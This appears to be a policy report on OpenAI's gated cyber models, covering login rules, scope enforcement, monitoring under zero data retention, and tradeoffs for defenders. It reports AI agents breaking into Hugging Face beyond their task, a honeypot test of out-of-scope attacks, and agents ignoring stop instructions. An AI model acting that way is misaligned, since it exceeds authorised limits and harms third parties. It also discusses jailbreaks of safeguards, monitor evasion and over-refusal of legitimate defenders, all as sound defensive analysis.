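OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and stay within authorised limits. By then, the onboarding guide required companies to enable and enforce single sign-on wherever they used Daybreak Red, so the rule also covered the older GPT-5.6-Cyber. This requirement closes the gap left by Google and Microsoft logins, and OpenAI can presumably check compliance in its own settings.

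Enforcing single sign-on does not replace everything in the May declaration, because a company can do so and still let employees log in with a password and a texted code. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, an Italian report on the model's safety document, adds that companies need multi-factor authentication, managed devices and the fewest permissions necessary. But a password and a texted code would also count as multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof. Anyone copying these rules should therefore explicitly ask for phishing-resistant login.

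By default, GPT-6 Cyber also requires companies to list the IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, from which they may send API requests. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that OpenAI rejects requests from any other address, even if they include a valid API key. Of these controls, this one protects best against a leaked API key, because a thief connecting from home couldn't use it.

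The API IP allowlist covers only API requests, so it doesn't restrict people who log in to ChatGPT. Companies can restrict those connections too, but OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes this as a separate, optional feature for Enterprise and Edu workspaces. A company that sets up only the API list may wrongly assume that it also restricts ChatGPT logins.

### An illustration: six testers in a company of 200

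This example uses an invented company to show how the November rules fit together. The company has 200 employees, six of whom test its own systems. OpenAI has approved it for Daybreak Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber, but not for GPT-6 Cyber.

1. An administrator submits the application that a tester has started, and OpenAI approves it.
2. The head of IT, who owns both the workspace and the API organisation, enforces single sign-on and requires hardware keys for it.
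3. The head of IT leaves Daybreak off for the workspace as a whole, creates a role for the six testers and enables Red for that role.
4. For automated tests, the head of IT creates a project called "internal testing" and enables Red there. The lead tester runs the project but cannot change this setting. The company's customer chatbot stays in another project with standard safeguards.
5. When testers need reduced refusals in Codex, they turn on the Daybreak switch.

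The other 194 employees have standard safeguards, so phishing one of them gives an attacker an ordinary account. The result of a theft depends on what the thief takes:

| Stolen item | What the thief could do | What the thief could not do |
|---|---|---|
| A tester's hardware key | Log in as the tester, if the thief also has the PIN and anything else the company's login requires | Log in with the device alone, if the company requires a PIN |
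| An API key from the testing project | Send requests to GPT-5.6-Cyber from anywhere until the company cancels the key | Log in to ChatGPT, or enable Red for another project |
| The same API key, where the company has an API allowlist | Send requests through the company's network, for example from an infected office computer | Use the key from an outside address |
| An API key from the chatbot's project | Use general models with standard safeguards | Reach GPT-5.6-Cyber |
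| A tester's open session | Use Codex as that tester and turn on the Daybreak switch | Change the settings for roles or projects |

The allowlist in the third row is optional for this company, because OpenAI requires it by default only for GPT-6 Cyber. Turning it on early would be worthwhile if the automated tests always run from the same office or data centre.

The head of IT's owner account is the most dangerous one to lose. A thief who controlled it might add an accomplice to the testing role or enable Red for another project. The company could reduce this risk by using it only for administration, from a separate computer, and by having a second person review role changes.

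### What secure accounts leave open

A dishonest tester passes all of these checks, because they are the right person logging in with their own hardware key, in the correct role and from the office network. Limiting access to six people reduces the number of people the company has to trust, but only monitoring what they ask the model to do is likely to reveal misuse.

An infected computer causes a similar problem even when the tester is honest. Malicious software can use the open session after the tester logs in, so the attacker never needs the hardware key. If the computer is in the office, its requests also come from an approved address. Managed devices help because the company can install updates and security software on them, but they can still become infected. For this reason, Litan recommended looking for unusual behaviour on an account.

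OpenAI forbids customers to share or sell their access, but sharing is hard to prevent. A tester can lend a colleague a hardware key and its PIN, and a team can put one API key in a script that everybody uses. If several testers use the same API key, their company may be unable to tell which of them sent a request. Giving each tester or tool a separate key makes requests easier to trace and lets the company cancel one key without stopping everyone's work. When a tester leaves, the company should replace any API key that person could have copied, because closing their login may not stop the key from working.

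Individuals can undo their own protection in the same way. If someone saves recovery keys in an online folder protected by a password, anyone who gets that password can get into the account after a 48-hour delay.

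## Monitoring use and enforcing the approved scope

A defender who passes the identity checks and logs in securely may still use the model only for approved work. The approved scope limits which systems a customer may test, which accounts the customer may work from and who may benefit from its access.

### What approval permits

By late November 2026, according to its help page, OpenAI allowed trusted access for authorised defensive work on systems, networks, accounts and data that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. For example, a bank can test its own payment servers, and it can test a supplier's servers if the supplier has explicitly agreed.

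The customer must work from the organisation, workspace and API project named in its approval. It may not resell its access, pass outsiders' requests through it or build it into a product that outsiders use. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve customers in these ways to its partner programme, which has separate agreements. Without these bans, outsiders could use the model through an approved customer without passing OpenAI's identity checks.

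Users must also accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids "the compromise of the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". That means altering a system's data, reading it without permission or putting the system out of action. Taken alone, the phrase would cover a successful penetration test, because a tester who gets into a client's database has compromised its confidentiality. The policy then names dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or "in excess of granted authorization", any one of which is enough to break the rule.

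The last phrase applies to someone who has permission and goes beyond it. Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test its appointments website on weekday nights in March, and the contract forbids taking the site offline or copying patient records. The firm would exceed its authorisation if it did any of the following:

- attacked the hospital's payroll server;
- carried on testing in April;
- flooded the website with traffic until it failed;
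- found a way into the patient records and downloaded them.

A check that only compared addresses with the contract would catch the attack on the payroll server. It could miss the other breaches, because the firm is allowed to test the website but broke the limits on when and how it could do so.

### From a signal to a ban

OpenAI's two-stage monitor judges individual answers. Actor-level enforcement means acting against an account because of its overall use, and it can catch a user whose requests each look acceptable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card describes a process with these steps:

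1. Signals accumulate on an account. OpenAI uses them to assess both the potential for misuse and the user's apparent intent.
2. If the account reaches a defined risk threshold, OpenAI may examine it more closely.
3. Software reviews the account, and in certain cases a person does too.
4. OpenAI decides how to respond. It may add monitoring, block more of the user's requests, suggest applying for TAC or withdraw the most advanced cyber capabilities. In more worrying cases, it may suspend or ban the account.

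OpenAI always prohibits malicious activity. It may also act against dual-use work if it sees signs of bad intent or escalation towards harm. For example, a user might ask how a login page checks passwords, then how to get past the check, and finally which companies use the same page. A security researcher could ask the first two questions for good reasons, but the third would make it more likely that the user is planning an intrusion.

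The suggestion to apply for TAC shows that OpenAI designed these responses partly for people outside the programme. Approved users are harder to judge because a penetration tester's routine work, such as writing exploits and scanning networks, would look dangerous on an ordinary account. OpenAI must either set higher thresholds for approved users or look for different signs, such as a sudden change of target. The system card says only that thresholds and practices vary by product and will change over time.

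OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field and that its monitors may flag valuable defensive work. It expanded TAC partly to give people doing such work a better route. The expansion helps researchers whose ordinary accounts keep triggering warnings, but does less for those already in the programme, whose approved work naturally includes requests that look suspicious.

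Suspension can also affect people who did nothing wrong. If OpenAI suspends a company's account over one tester's conduct, the tester's colleagues may lose access to the model while they are dealing with a break-in.

OpenAI has since added a gentler option to GPT-6 Astra, a general model it launched in September. It trained the model to be able to refuse more cautiously for users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI can therefore make the model stricter for one user without training a separate version, and a user under suspicion could keep working on ordinary tasks while OpenAI investigates.

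### The same commands on different targets

Penetration testers routinely break into computers with the owner's permission, but doing so without permission is a crime in most countries. In OpenAI's May demonstration, GPT-5.5-Cyber received a request to run an exploit against a web address. If a tester replaced their own server's address with a competitor's, the exploit and commands could stay the same.

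The provider usually sees the commands a tester runs but not the contract that defines which systems the tester may test. It may not be able to identify the target from its address either, because companies number the machines on their internal networks from the same reserved ranges. The address 10.0.0.5 might be a printer at one firm and a payroll server at another, and only someone who knows which network the tester is on can tell which machine it refers to.

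A provider has several ways to narrow this gap, each with a different weakness:

| Remedy | How it works | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared targets | The customer lists its authorised systems, and software compares requests with the list | Typing errors and attacks on unlisted systems | A false list, or forbidden methods used on a listed system |
| Attestation | The customer signs a statement that its work is authorised | Nothing at the time, though it establishes who is responsible later | Carelessness and lies |
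| Checks on actions | Software examines risky steps before an AI agent takes them | An agent that strays from its instructions or is about to cause damage | A user who gives the agent false permission |
| Human review | A person compares the activity with the contract and can contact the system's owner | Forged permission, or misuse of a genuine contract | Anything the reviewer can't see |

In May, OpenAI promised "approved-use scoping" for GPT-5.5-Cyber, but did not explain how specific the scope would be. A monitor can detect out-of-scope use much more easily when the approval lists 40 servers and a closing date than when it covers "our own systems." The published steps in OpenAI's later onboarding guide do not include a list of targets. The network allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber does not serve as one, because it does not limit which systems the customer attacks.

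At the top tier, a provider could ask for more than signed promises without reading every contract. Before each job, the customer could enter the target addresses, the dates and any forbidden methods, and software could check requests against these details. This would add a few minutes to a two-week test.

### Checking an agent's actions

An AI agent can leave the approved scope even when its user is careful, so OpenAI has also added checks on what agents do. In August, it strongly encouraged Daybreak customers who use Codex to switch from full-access mode to auto-review. In this mode, software evaluates actions that need elevated permissions before the agent takes them, and can block those that carry a significant risk of destruction.

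Customers can write their own review policy and use permission profiles to limit what the agent may do. The firm testing the hospital's website could allow connections to that site alone and block bulk downloads. Of the controls OpenAI has described, these come closest to comparing each action with the user's authorisation. They protect an honest firm from unauthorised actions by its own agent. However, because the customer writes the rules, a dishonest firm can write a policy that allows the attack, and OpenAI recommends auto-review without requiring it.

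OpenAI has also trained its newest cyber model to respect the scope that users set. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) links this training to an incident in July, when agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. For the launch in November, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a hard task and places poorly protected support services within its reach. A run counts as a scope violation if the model attacks any of them.

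Without deployment safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of scope in 5.51% of graded runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber once it added the instructions. This is a large improvement, especially for agents that work for hours without supervision.

The test measures whether an agent will take an easy but forbidden route, but not what happens when a user falsely tells it that a target is authorised. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also trained the model to be more cautious about user intent. That may help when a request reveals bad intent, but a false claim of permission can look exactly like a true one.

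Customers can also enforce the scope outside the model. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that model guardrails were never the control plane for defence (the layer that controls what is allowed on a network). Illumio sells network controls, so it has an interest in this view, but the point is sound. A firewall that lets the testing machine reach only the hospital's website will stop a mistaken attack on the clinic across town, whatever the model does. This works without OpenAI seeing the contract, but someone at the testing firm has to set up the firewall correctly.

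### Why security firms want Zero Data Retention

Human review would resolve many doubtful cases, but the reviewer needs to see what the user did. Security firms have good reasons to object to this, because their prompts may contain a client's source code, a map of its network or an unfixed flaw. A stored copy would be valuable to a thief, and keeping one may break the firm's promises to its client.

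Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), OpenAI's staff can't review eligible API customers' prompts and answers, because the company doesn't keep them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives one exception for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps because US law requires it to report such material. Automated safety checks still run under ZDR, but until August 2026 they assessed each interaction separately.

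That is a serious limitation because some attacks can be detected only by looking at several requests together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI also mentions users who repeatedly probe the safeguards or coordinate across several accounts, and an agent that continues after its user tells it to stop, which a check of a single message could easily miss.

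When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it warned that access to permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention (ZDR). It was particularly concerned about third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. The wording left room for exceptions, and the May announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber promised misuse monitoring without mentioning ZDR. A security firm that needed confidentiality therefore had to ask OpenAI whether ZDR was available before planning work that relied on the model.

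Approval for trusted access does not include zero data retention, which customers must arrange separately. Individuals on consumer ChatGPT plans cannot get it. An independent researcher with Daybreak Blue on such a plan therefore gets less confidentiality than a large company can negotiate, even when both examine equally sensitive code.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August as a way to monitor patterns of use while keeping ZDR. According to its description, the system works as follows:

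1. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together and look for signs of misuse.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. Its staff do not see the prompts or answers, even after a flag.
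4. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it using its own records.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act. A customer who wants to appeal or explain its work can choose to share the relevant material.

By late November, Private Safety Processing was part of the setup for GPT-6 Cyber. On its help page, OpenAI tells customers whose projects use ZDR to check that it is in place if a request to the model fails. The page lists no such condition for the older cyber models.

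Under this arrangement, the "zero" in Zero Data Retention (ZDR) refers only to what OpenAI can keep and read. Someone must still keep a record so that there is something to compare. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research making this point. Gogia considers the design feasible but thinks verification is the hard part, and says ZDR moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer.

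An alert about live exploitation of a high-severity flaw could describe a crime or authorised penetration testing. OpenAI would know the alert's category and severity, but would depend on the customer for evidence of which it was. This works when the customer is honest and can check the tester's contract and explain what happened, but it is less reassuring when the customer is the suspect. The automated system could distinguish crime from authorised testing more reliably if it also had a list of authorised targets, but OpenAI's preview does not mention one.

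*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another which software it is running, so a customer could confirm that a monitor does only what the provider promised. The talk also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because the provider may need to change a monitor quickly when attackers find a way around it, but the customer needs to know that the new version won't expose its data.

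In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data for its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help it detect attacks, a policy that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with OpenAI's plan. The two companies' policies have since become more similar. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported that from 23 November Anthropic was letting business customers store the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys.

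Anthropic's software will occasionally scan the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. The customer gets an alert with details of the related transcript, and Anthropic gets an alert but can't see the data. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms. OpenAI and Anthropic have evidently both concluded that they can't expect every important customer to hand over its data, and both now rely on customers to help investigate.

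### What changed on Amazon Bedrock

In August, OpenAI made Daybreak available on the kind of third-party platform it had worried about in April. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced both tiers on Amazon Bedrock, with GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. Customers still had to enrol with OpenAI first, so the company kept control over access, but it gave up some visibility into how they used the models.

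AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, told customers that they did not have to share their data with OpenAI to use either model. If a classifier flags a customer's traffic, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days and processes it with software. Customers can also ask AWS for zero data retention (ZDR). AWS's marketplace listing restricts GPT-5.6-Cyber to systems the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, which are the same limits as on OpenAI's own platform.

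| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | What the AI developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with ZDR alone | OpenAI keeps none after processing | Signals from checks on single interactions |
| OpenAI with ZDR and Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted with the customer's keys | The category and severity of alerts |
| Anthropic's customer-held storage | In the customer's cloud account for 30 days | Alerts without the related data |
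| Daybreak on Bedrock | AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days, unless the customer has ZDR | No customer data by default |

Bedrock appeals to security teams because their work stays inside an environment they already control. AWS logs access to the models in CloudTrail, its activity record, so a company can investigate its own staff. It is less clear who would investigate the company itself. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available* lists account-level enforcement for persistent patterns among the safeguards. AWS also promises that none of its operators can access prompts or answers. If that also applies to flagged traffic, a human reviewer would have little to examine unless the customer supplied the prompts and answers.

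OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether AWS passes alerts to OpenAI or which company would suspend a customer. Anyone copying this arrangement should settle both points in the contract between the developer and the cloud provider, because otherwise each may assume that the other is monitoring use.

OpenAI has been more careful with GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest cyber model. The first customers reach it through OpenAI's own API and Codex, and the November help page gives Bedrock identifiers only for the two GPT-5.6 models. This fits the April warning about third-party platforms, although OpenAI has not cited that concern as the reason.

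### What OpenAI does not publish

OpenAI's account of enforcement gives no figures for how many approved accounts it has reviewed, restricted or banned, or how often a person took part. In August, OpenAI promised improved monitoring within weeks, but without those figures outsiders can't tell whether the improvement worked. OpenAI has good reasons to keep its exact thresholds secret. If attackers knew, for example, that 20 suspicious requests in a day triggered a review, they would stop at 19. Publishing totals wouldn't help them avoid review in this way.

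Error rates matter most because misuse is probably rare among vetted users, so even a monitor that seems accurate can flag mostly honest accounts. If 10 of 10,000 approved accounts belonged to attackers, a monitor that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest accounts would flag about 109 accounts, roughly 100 of them belonging to honest defenders. Banning every flagged account would remove about 11 defenders for each attacker, while ignoring the flags would leave nine detectable attackers active.

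These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's monitor may be much better or worse. They show why OpenAI should investigate a flag before banning the account, and why a monitor's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. OpenAI could publish both rates twice a year for each tier, along with the number of successful appeals and the typical time to restore a wrongly suspended account. These figures would not help an attacker stay below the threshold, and a hospital could use them to judge how likely it was to lose access to the model during an emergency.

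## Judging whether the gate holds and what it costs defenders

A scheme like Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) can fail by letting a harmful user get the restricted capability or by keeping it from a legitimate defender. Anyone judging the scheme has to count both errors, because OpenAI could eliminate the first by rejecting every applicant or the second by approving every applicant.

### A worked example with invented numbers

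Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. The example rests on these assumptions, none of which comes from OpenAI:

- Screening stops 60 of the 100 malicious applicants.
- Screening also wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 legitimate applicants, or 495 people.
- Thieves take over 0.5% of the legitimate accounts in a year.
- Stronger login, such as a hardware key, prevents 90% of those thefts.

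Screening leaves 9,405 legitimate accounts and 40 malicious ones. With ordinary login, attackers then steal about 47 of the legitimate accounts, more than the 40 malicious ones that passed screening. With stronger login, they steal about 5.

The table also includes stricter screening and an appeals process. Stricter screening stops 80 malicious applicants instead of 60 but wrongly rejects 10% of legitimate ones. The appeals process admits four in five of the legitimate applicants who were wrongly rejected, but it also admits 3 of the 60 malicious applicants whom screening had stopped.

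| Policy | Defenders approved | Defenders wrongly rejected | Impostors approved | Accounts stolen in a year | Total in attackers' hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic screening, ordinary login | 9,405 | 495 | 40 | 47 | 87 |
| Stricter screening, ordinary login | 8,910 | 990 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Basic screening, stronger login | 9,405 | 495 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Basic screening, stronger login, appeals | 9,801 | 99 | 43 | 5 | 48 |

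Stronger login nearly halves the number of accounts attackers control, and its main drawback for defenders is the trouble of setting it up. Stricter screening achieves about half that reduction and turns away 495 more defenders. Stronger login is the better option as long as attackers would otherwise steal more than about 0.25% of accounts a year.

Once login is strong, 40 of the 45 remaining bad accounts belong to impostors. Tightening the screening would then remove about 20 attackers but also shut out 495 defenders, roughly 24 for each attacker. That might be acceptable for the most permissive tier but would be hard to justify for Daybreak Blue. Appeals offer a much better tradeoff, since they restore 396 defenders and admit three attackers, but as of late November, OpenAI had not described a way to appeal.

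Counting accounts gives a thief who loses access after an afternoon the same weight as an impostor who stays all year. Suppose impostors keep their access for an average of 200 days and thieves for 10. With ordinary login, the 40 impostors would have 8,000 days of access in total and the 47 thieves only 470. Detecting impostors twice as fast would eliminate 4,000 of those days, far more than any login rule could. Days of access are an imperfect measure too, because ten days is plenty of time to write an exploit with an AI agent.

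Based on these numbers, a provider should require strong login from everyone because it adds little burden, then focus on monitoring and appeals, and reserve the strictest screening for the top tier. OpenAI has followed the recommendation on login, with its June and September rules, more closely than the one on appeals.

### Attackers who never apply

The example covers only attackers with an approved account. Others can use the public model and try to get past its safeguards.

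OpenAI says that before GPT-5.5's release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the model's public cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work and could not verify the final fix. In July, OpenAI reported that AISI had also got past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing up to that model's release, and that AISI expected further tests to find similar weaknesses.

These results matter because an attacker will take the easiest route. Suppose a false applicant needs a forged passport, a shell company and three weeks to get approved. If an expert can get the same exploit from the public model in a day, nobody will bother with a false application, and a better identity check will not make anyone safer. Restricting the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber achieved little against an attacker with that ability, but restricting the June version still kept a more capable model out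 of reach.

Six hours of expert work is an obstacle for a criminal without that expertise, but less of one for criminals as a group, because one person can find a method that works across many requests and sell it to the rest. In the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI had information about the safeguards that attackers would lack, so an outsider would probably need longer. OpenAI accepts that some such methods are likely to exist for any model, and aims to ensure that finding them takes a lot of time and resources.

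OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses testers reported. The final GPT-5.5 safeguards blocked every serious attack that OpenAI's other outside testers had verified. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its own automated search for attacks and reduced the success rate of the strongest one from 10.0% to 0%. These figures cover attacks OpenAI already knew about, and AISI kept finding new ones.

The safeguards underlying the access controls have improved unevenly. On difficult cases OpenAI drew from real use, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy 98.1% of the time, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5. The monitor around the model caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples, compared with 94.8% in biology. OpenAI did not publish a false alarm rate with those figures, so readers cannot tell from them how many legitimate requests the monitor stops.

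A detection rate of 80.6% also offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If the monitor had the same independent chance of catching each of five attempts, it would miss at least one about 66% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI chose hard examples, so this is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed. But the calculation helps explain why OpenAI also assesses an account's overall use, since an account with four blocked attempts already looks suspicious.

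A penetration tester's account remains valuable to an attacker who can already get past the public safeguards, because constant exploit-writing looks normal on that account.

OpenAI's test with Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, gives some idea of the damage such an account could do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that the two companies tested protections for the permissive Daybreak Red models in a controlled lab, with requests ranging from exploring a network to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without authorisation. Rob T. Lee, Dragos's chief AI officer, said that a model set loose on a mock power plant found two unknown flaws in engineering software for protective relays, the devices that cut off power when something goes wrong. Lee's account is good evidence of what the model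 can do, but it doesn't include how often the protections stopped it.

### Refusals after approval

Approved defenders still meet refusals, as the August completion rates showed, so the 495 wrongly rejected defenders in the example are not the only ones hindered. OpenAI said, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse penetration testing of live business systems even without its outer safeguards.

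The next generation of models had the same problem. OpenAI's RemoteExploitBench tests whether models can write working exploits for known flaws in applications such as GitLab, which stores companies' source code, and PostgreSQL, a widely used database. According to kv.by's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them.

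OpenAI intends this kind of work for Daybreak Red, so Blue was working as designed. But defenders need to do this work too. A company that runs its own GitLab server may want to know whether a newly published flaw works against its setup before it takes the server offline to install a patch. If the company has Red, it can ask the model to build a test. An independent researcher helping a small charity with its GitLab server cannot, because by November individuals could apply only for Blue.

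The harm a refusal does to defenders also depends on when it comes. A consultant writing a report can do the refused step by hand the next day, but a team under attack may not have a day to work out which of its 300 servers the intruder can break into. Completion rates count both refusals equally, so they can understate the harm of a refusal in an emergency.

The Vanguard USA, summarising a TechCrunch report from November, wrote that some security researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Anyone can download, run and modify open-weight models.

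The researchers are right about permissions. AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. Their case is weaker on overall ability, because Blue gives users a leading model for reviewing code, investigating incidents and checking patches. A researcher with Blue may therefore be ahead of an attacker in repairing software but behind in proving that a flaw is exploitable.

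Defenders can also download the open models, which need not be expensive to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, compared with roughly $85 for older Anthropic models. A privately hosted model also sends no client data to its developer, which many security firms would welcome.

This option makes exclusion less damaging than if OpenAI's models were the only ones available. But a defender who takes it works with a weaker model than the best available, and OpenAI can no longer see how that person works or learn where its safeguards are too strict. If many verified testers keep an open model for the jobs that Blue refuses, OpenAI will limit their access without reducing the number of exploits they write.

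### Whether open models make the gate pointless

The researchers' complaint leads to a broader objection that if attackers can download a capable model, restricting one company's model may inconvenience defenders without stopping anyone. Lawfare gives this view some support, describing open-weight models as "extremely useful in orchestrating various offensive cybersecurity tasks". It cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released in late January 2026, which was competitive on structured security tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both at most about two months old when Kimi came out. But Kimi was not as good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skills that matter most for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

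AISI measured the gap more directly. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and thought its setup might slightly underestimate the open models.

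If the same gap applied to GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, an open model with similar security skills would appear between late August and late November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were unusually large advances that open models might not match as quickly. Still, the estimate suggests that OpenAI's gate could keep the May preview's abilities away from most attackers for months at best.

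A few months can be enough if defenders use them to patch. Suppose a vendor finds a flaw in the controller for a water pump in June and releases a patch in July. A utility that installs the patch in August fixes the flaw before a comparable open model is likely to exist. If the utility waits until the following spring, the restriction will not have helped it, because attackers will have had an open model for months.

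In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that hacking frameworks had become widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks direct groups of AI agents through an attack. Developers built many of them for red teams, and criminals then adopted them. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission in October.

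The frameworks are easy to find online. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reported that the security company Infrawatch had tracked 10,848 services on 8,105 machines running the frameworks. Legitimate testers also use these tools, so the figures don't show how many attackers there are.

This supports part of the objection. The attackers the NCSC observed did not need GPT-5.5-Cyber, and no identity check at OpenAI would have stopped those using open models. But the agency also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They got in through leaked or default passwords, unprotected connections between programs and badly configured systems. The NCSC's report does not show that attackers could do harder work, such as finding unknown flaws or chaining exploits, with the models they had.

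The objection is therefore strong for routine attacks and much weaker for advanced ones, at least until open models catch up. It is also a better argument against strict limits on Blue than against limits on Red. Refusing to help a verified defender test a known flaw achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from a free model. But denying unverified users a model that finds unknown browser flaws can still delay attacks they could not otherwise carry out.

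Many organisations have more urgent needs than access to either tier. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A small utility would probably gain more from changing its default passwords and taking forgotten services off the internet than from an account with OpenAI.

### Resold and stolen access

The NCSC's mention of illegal resellers points to a weakness in the worked example, which counts each bad account as one attacker. A reseller obtains an account or an API key, honestly or by theft, and passes strangers' requests through it for a fee. If one of the 45 bad accounts in the example belonged to a reseller with 50 customers, the number of attackers with access would rise from 45 to 94. One such account can do more harm than stricter screening would prevent.

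Resale is also modest evidence against the open-weight objection. If open models met every need, attackers would have less reason to pay for access to closed ones. But some may buy stolen keys because they are cheaper and easier than running a model, not because closed models are better for attacks.

The agency does not say which models the resellers offer. A buyer might want ordinary access to a public model to avoid a ban or hide a payment, and a leaked key from a developer without approval for restricted models would be enough for that. The report is evidence of a trade in API access, but not of a trade in GPT-5.5-Cyber or Claude Mythos Preview.

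Restricting a model to a few invited organisations reduces the number of impostors far more reliably than the number of careless employees, so accounts can still be stolen. Anthropic began Project Glasswing with roughly 50 organisations. If each gave 20 people access to Mythos Preview, thieves could target about 1,000 accounts, as well as any contractors' computers connected to them.

Readers judging a reported case of unauthorised access need to know whether the outsider reached the restricted model itself or only a company's general account. They also need to know how the person got in, because a stolen key, a dishonest employee and a false application each require a different fix. The length of access and the requests made give some idea of the harm.

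OpenAI's controls now suit this problem better. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include protections against stolen credentials, and The Vanguard USA reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Together with the list of approved network addresses, these measures should make a leaked key much harder to sell. They do less against an approved customer who secretly resells access, because that customer can send strangers' requests through its own network. Varied requests about many unrelated companies would be a useful warning sign, although a busy testing firm's work would look similar.

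### Figures that would allow a verdict

OpenAI publishes completion rates, benchmark scores and the number of organisations in the programme. None of these reveals how often the gate makes either error. The following figures would, if OpenAI or an outside body published them for each tier:

| Figure | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Share of staged false applications that win approval | How many impostors get in |
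| Share of rejected applicants whom a second review finds eligible | How many defenders screening wrongly excludes |
| Confirmed cases of theft and resale, with the days until detection | How well login rules and monitoring work |
| Refusal rate on a sample of approved defenders' everyday requests | The cost that remains after approval |
| Hours that outside experts need to get past the final public safeguards | Whether attackers have any reason to apply |
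| Share of investigated attacks that used open, public or restricted models | Whether the gate covers the route attackers take |
| Flaws repaired with each tier, and the time from discovery to installed patch | How much defenders gain from early access |

Measuring how many impostors get in and how many legitimate applicants are refused requires deliberate tests, because ordinary records don't show undetected impostors. With OpenAI's permission, an auditor could submit 100 false applications of varying quality and count how many succeed. If 40 did, the true rate for similar applications would probably lie between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to decide whether screening needs work. Real impostors might be more or less convincing than the auditor's, and the test would need repeating as forgers improve. To measure wrongful rejections, a trained reviewer could re-examine a random sample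 of refused applications without seeing the original result.

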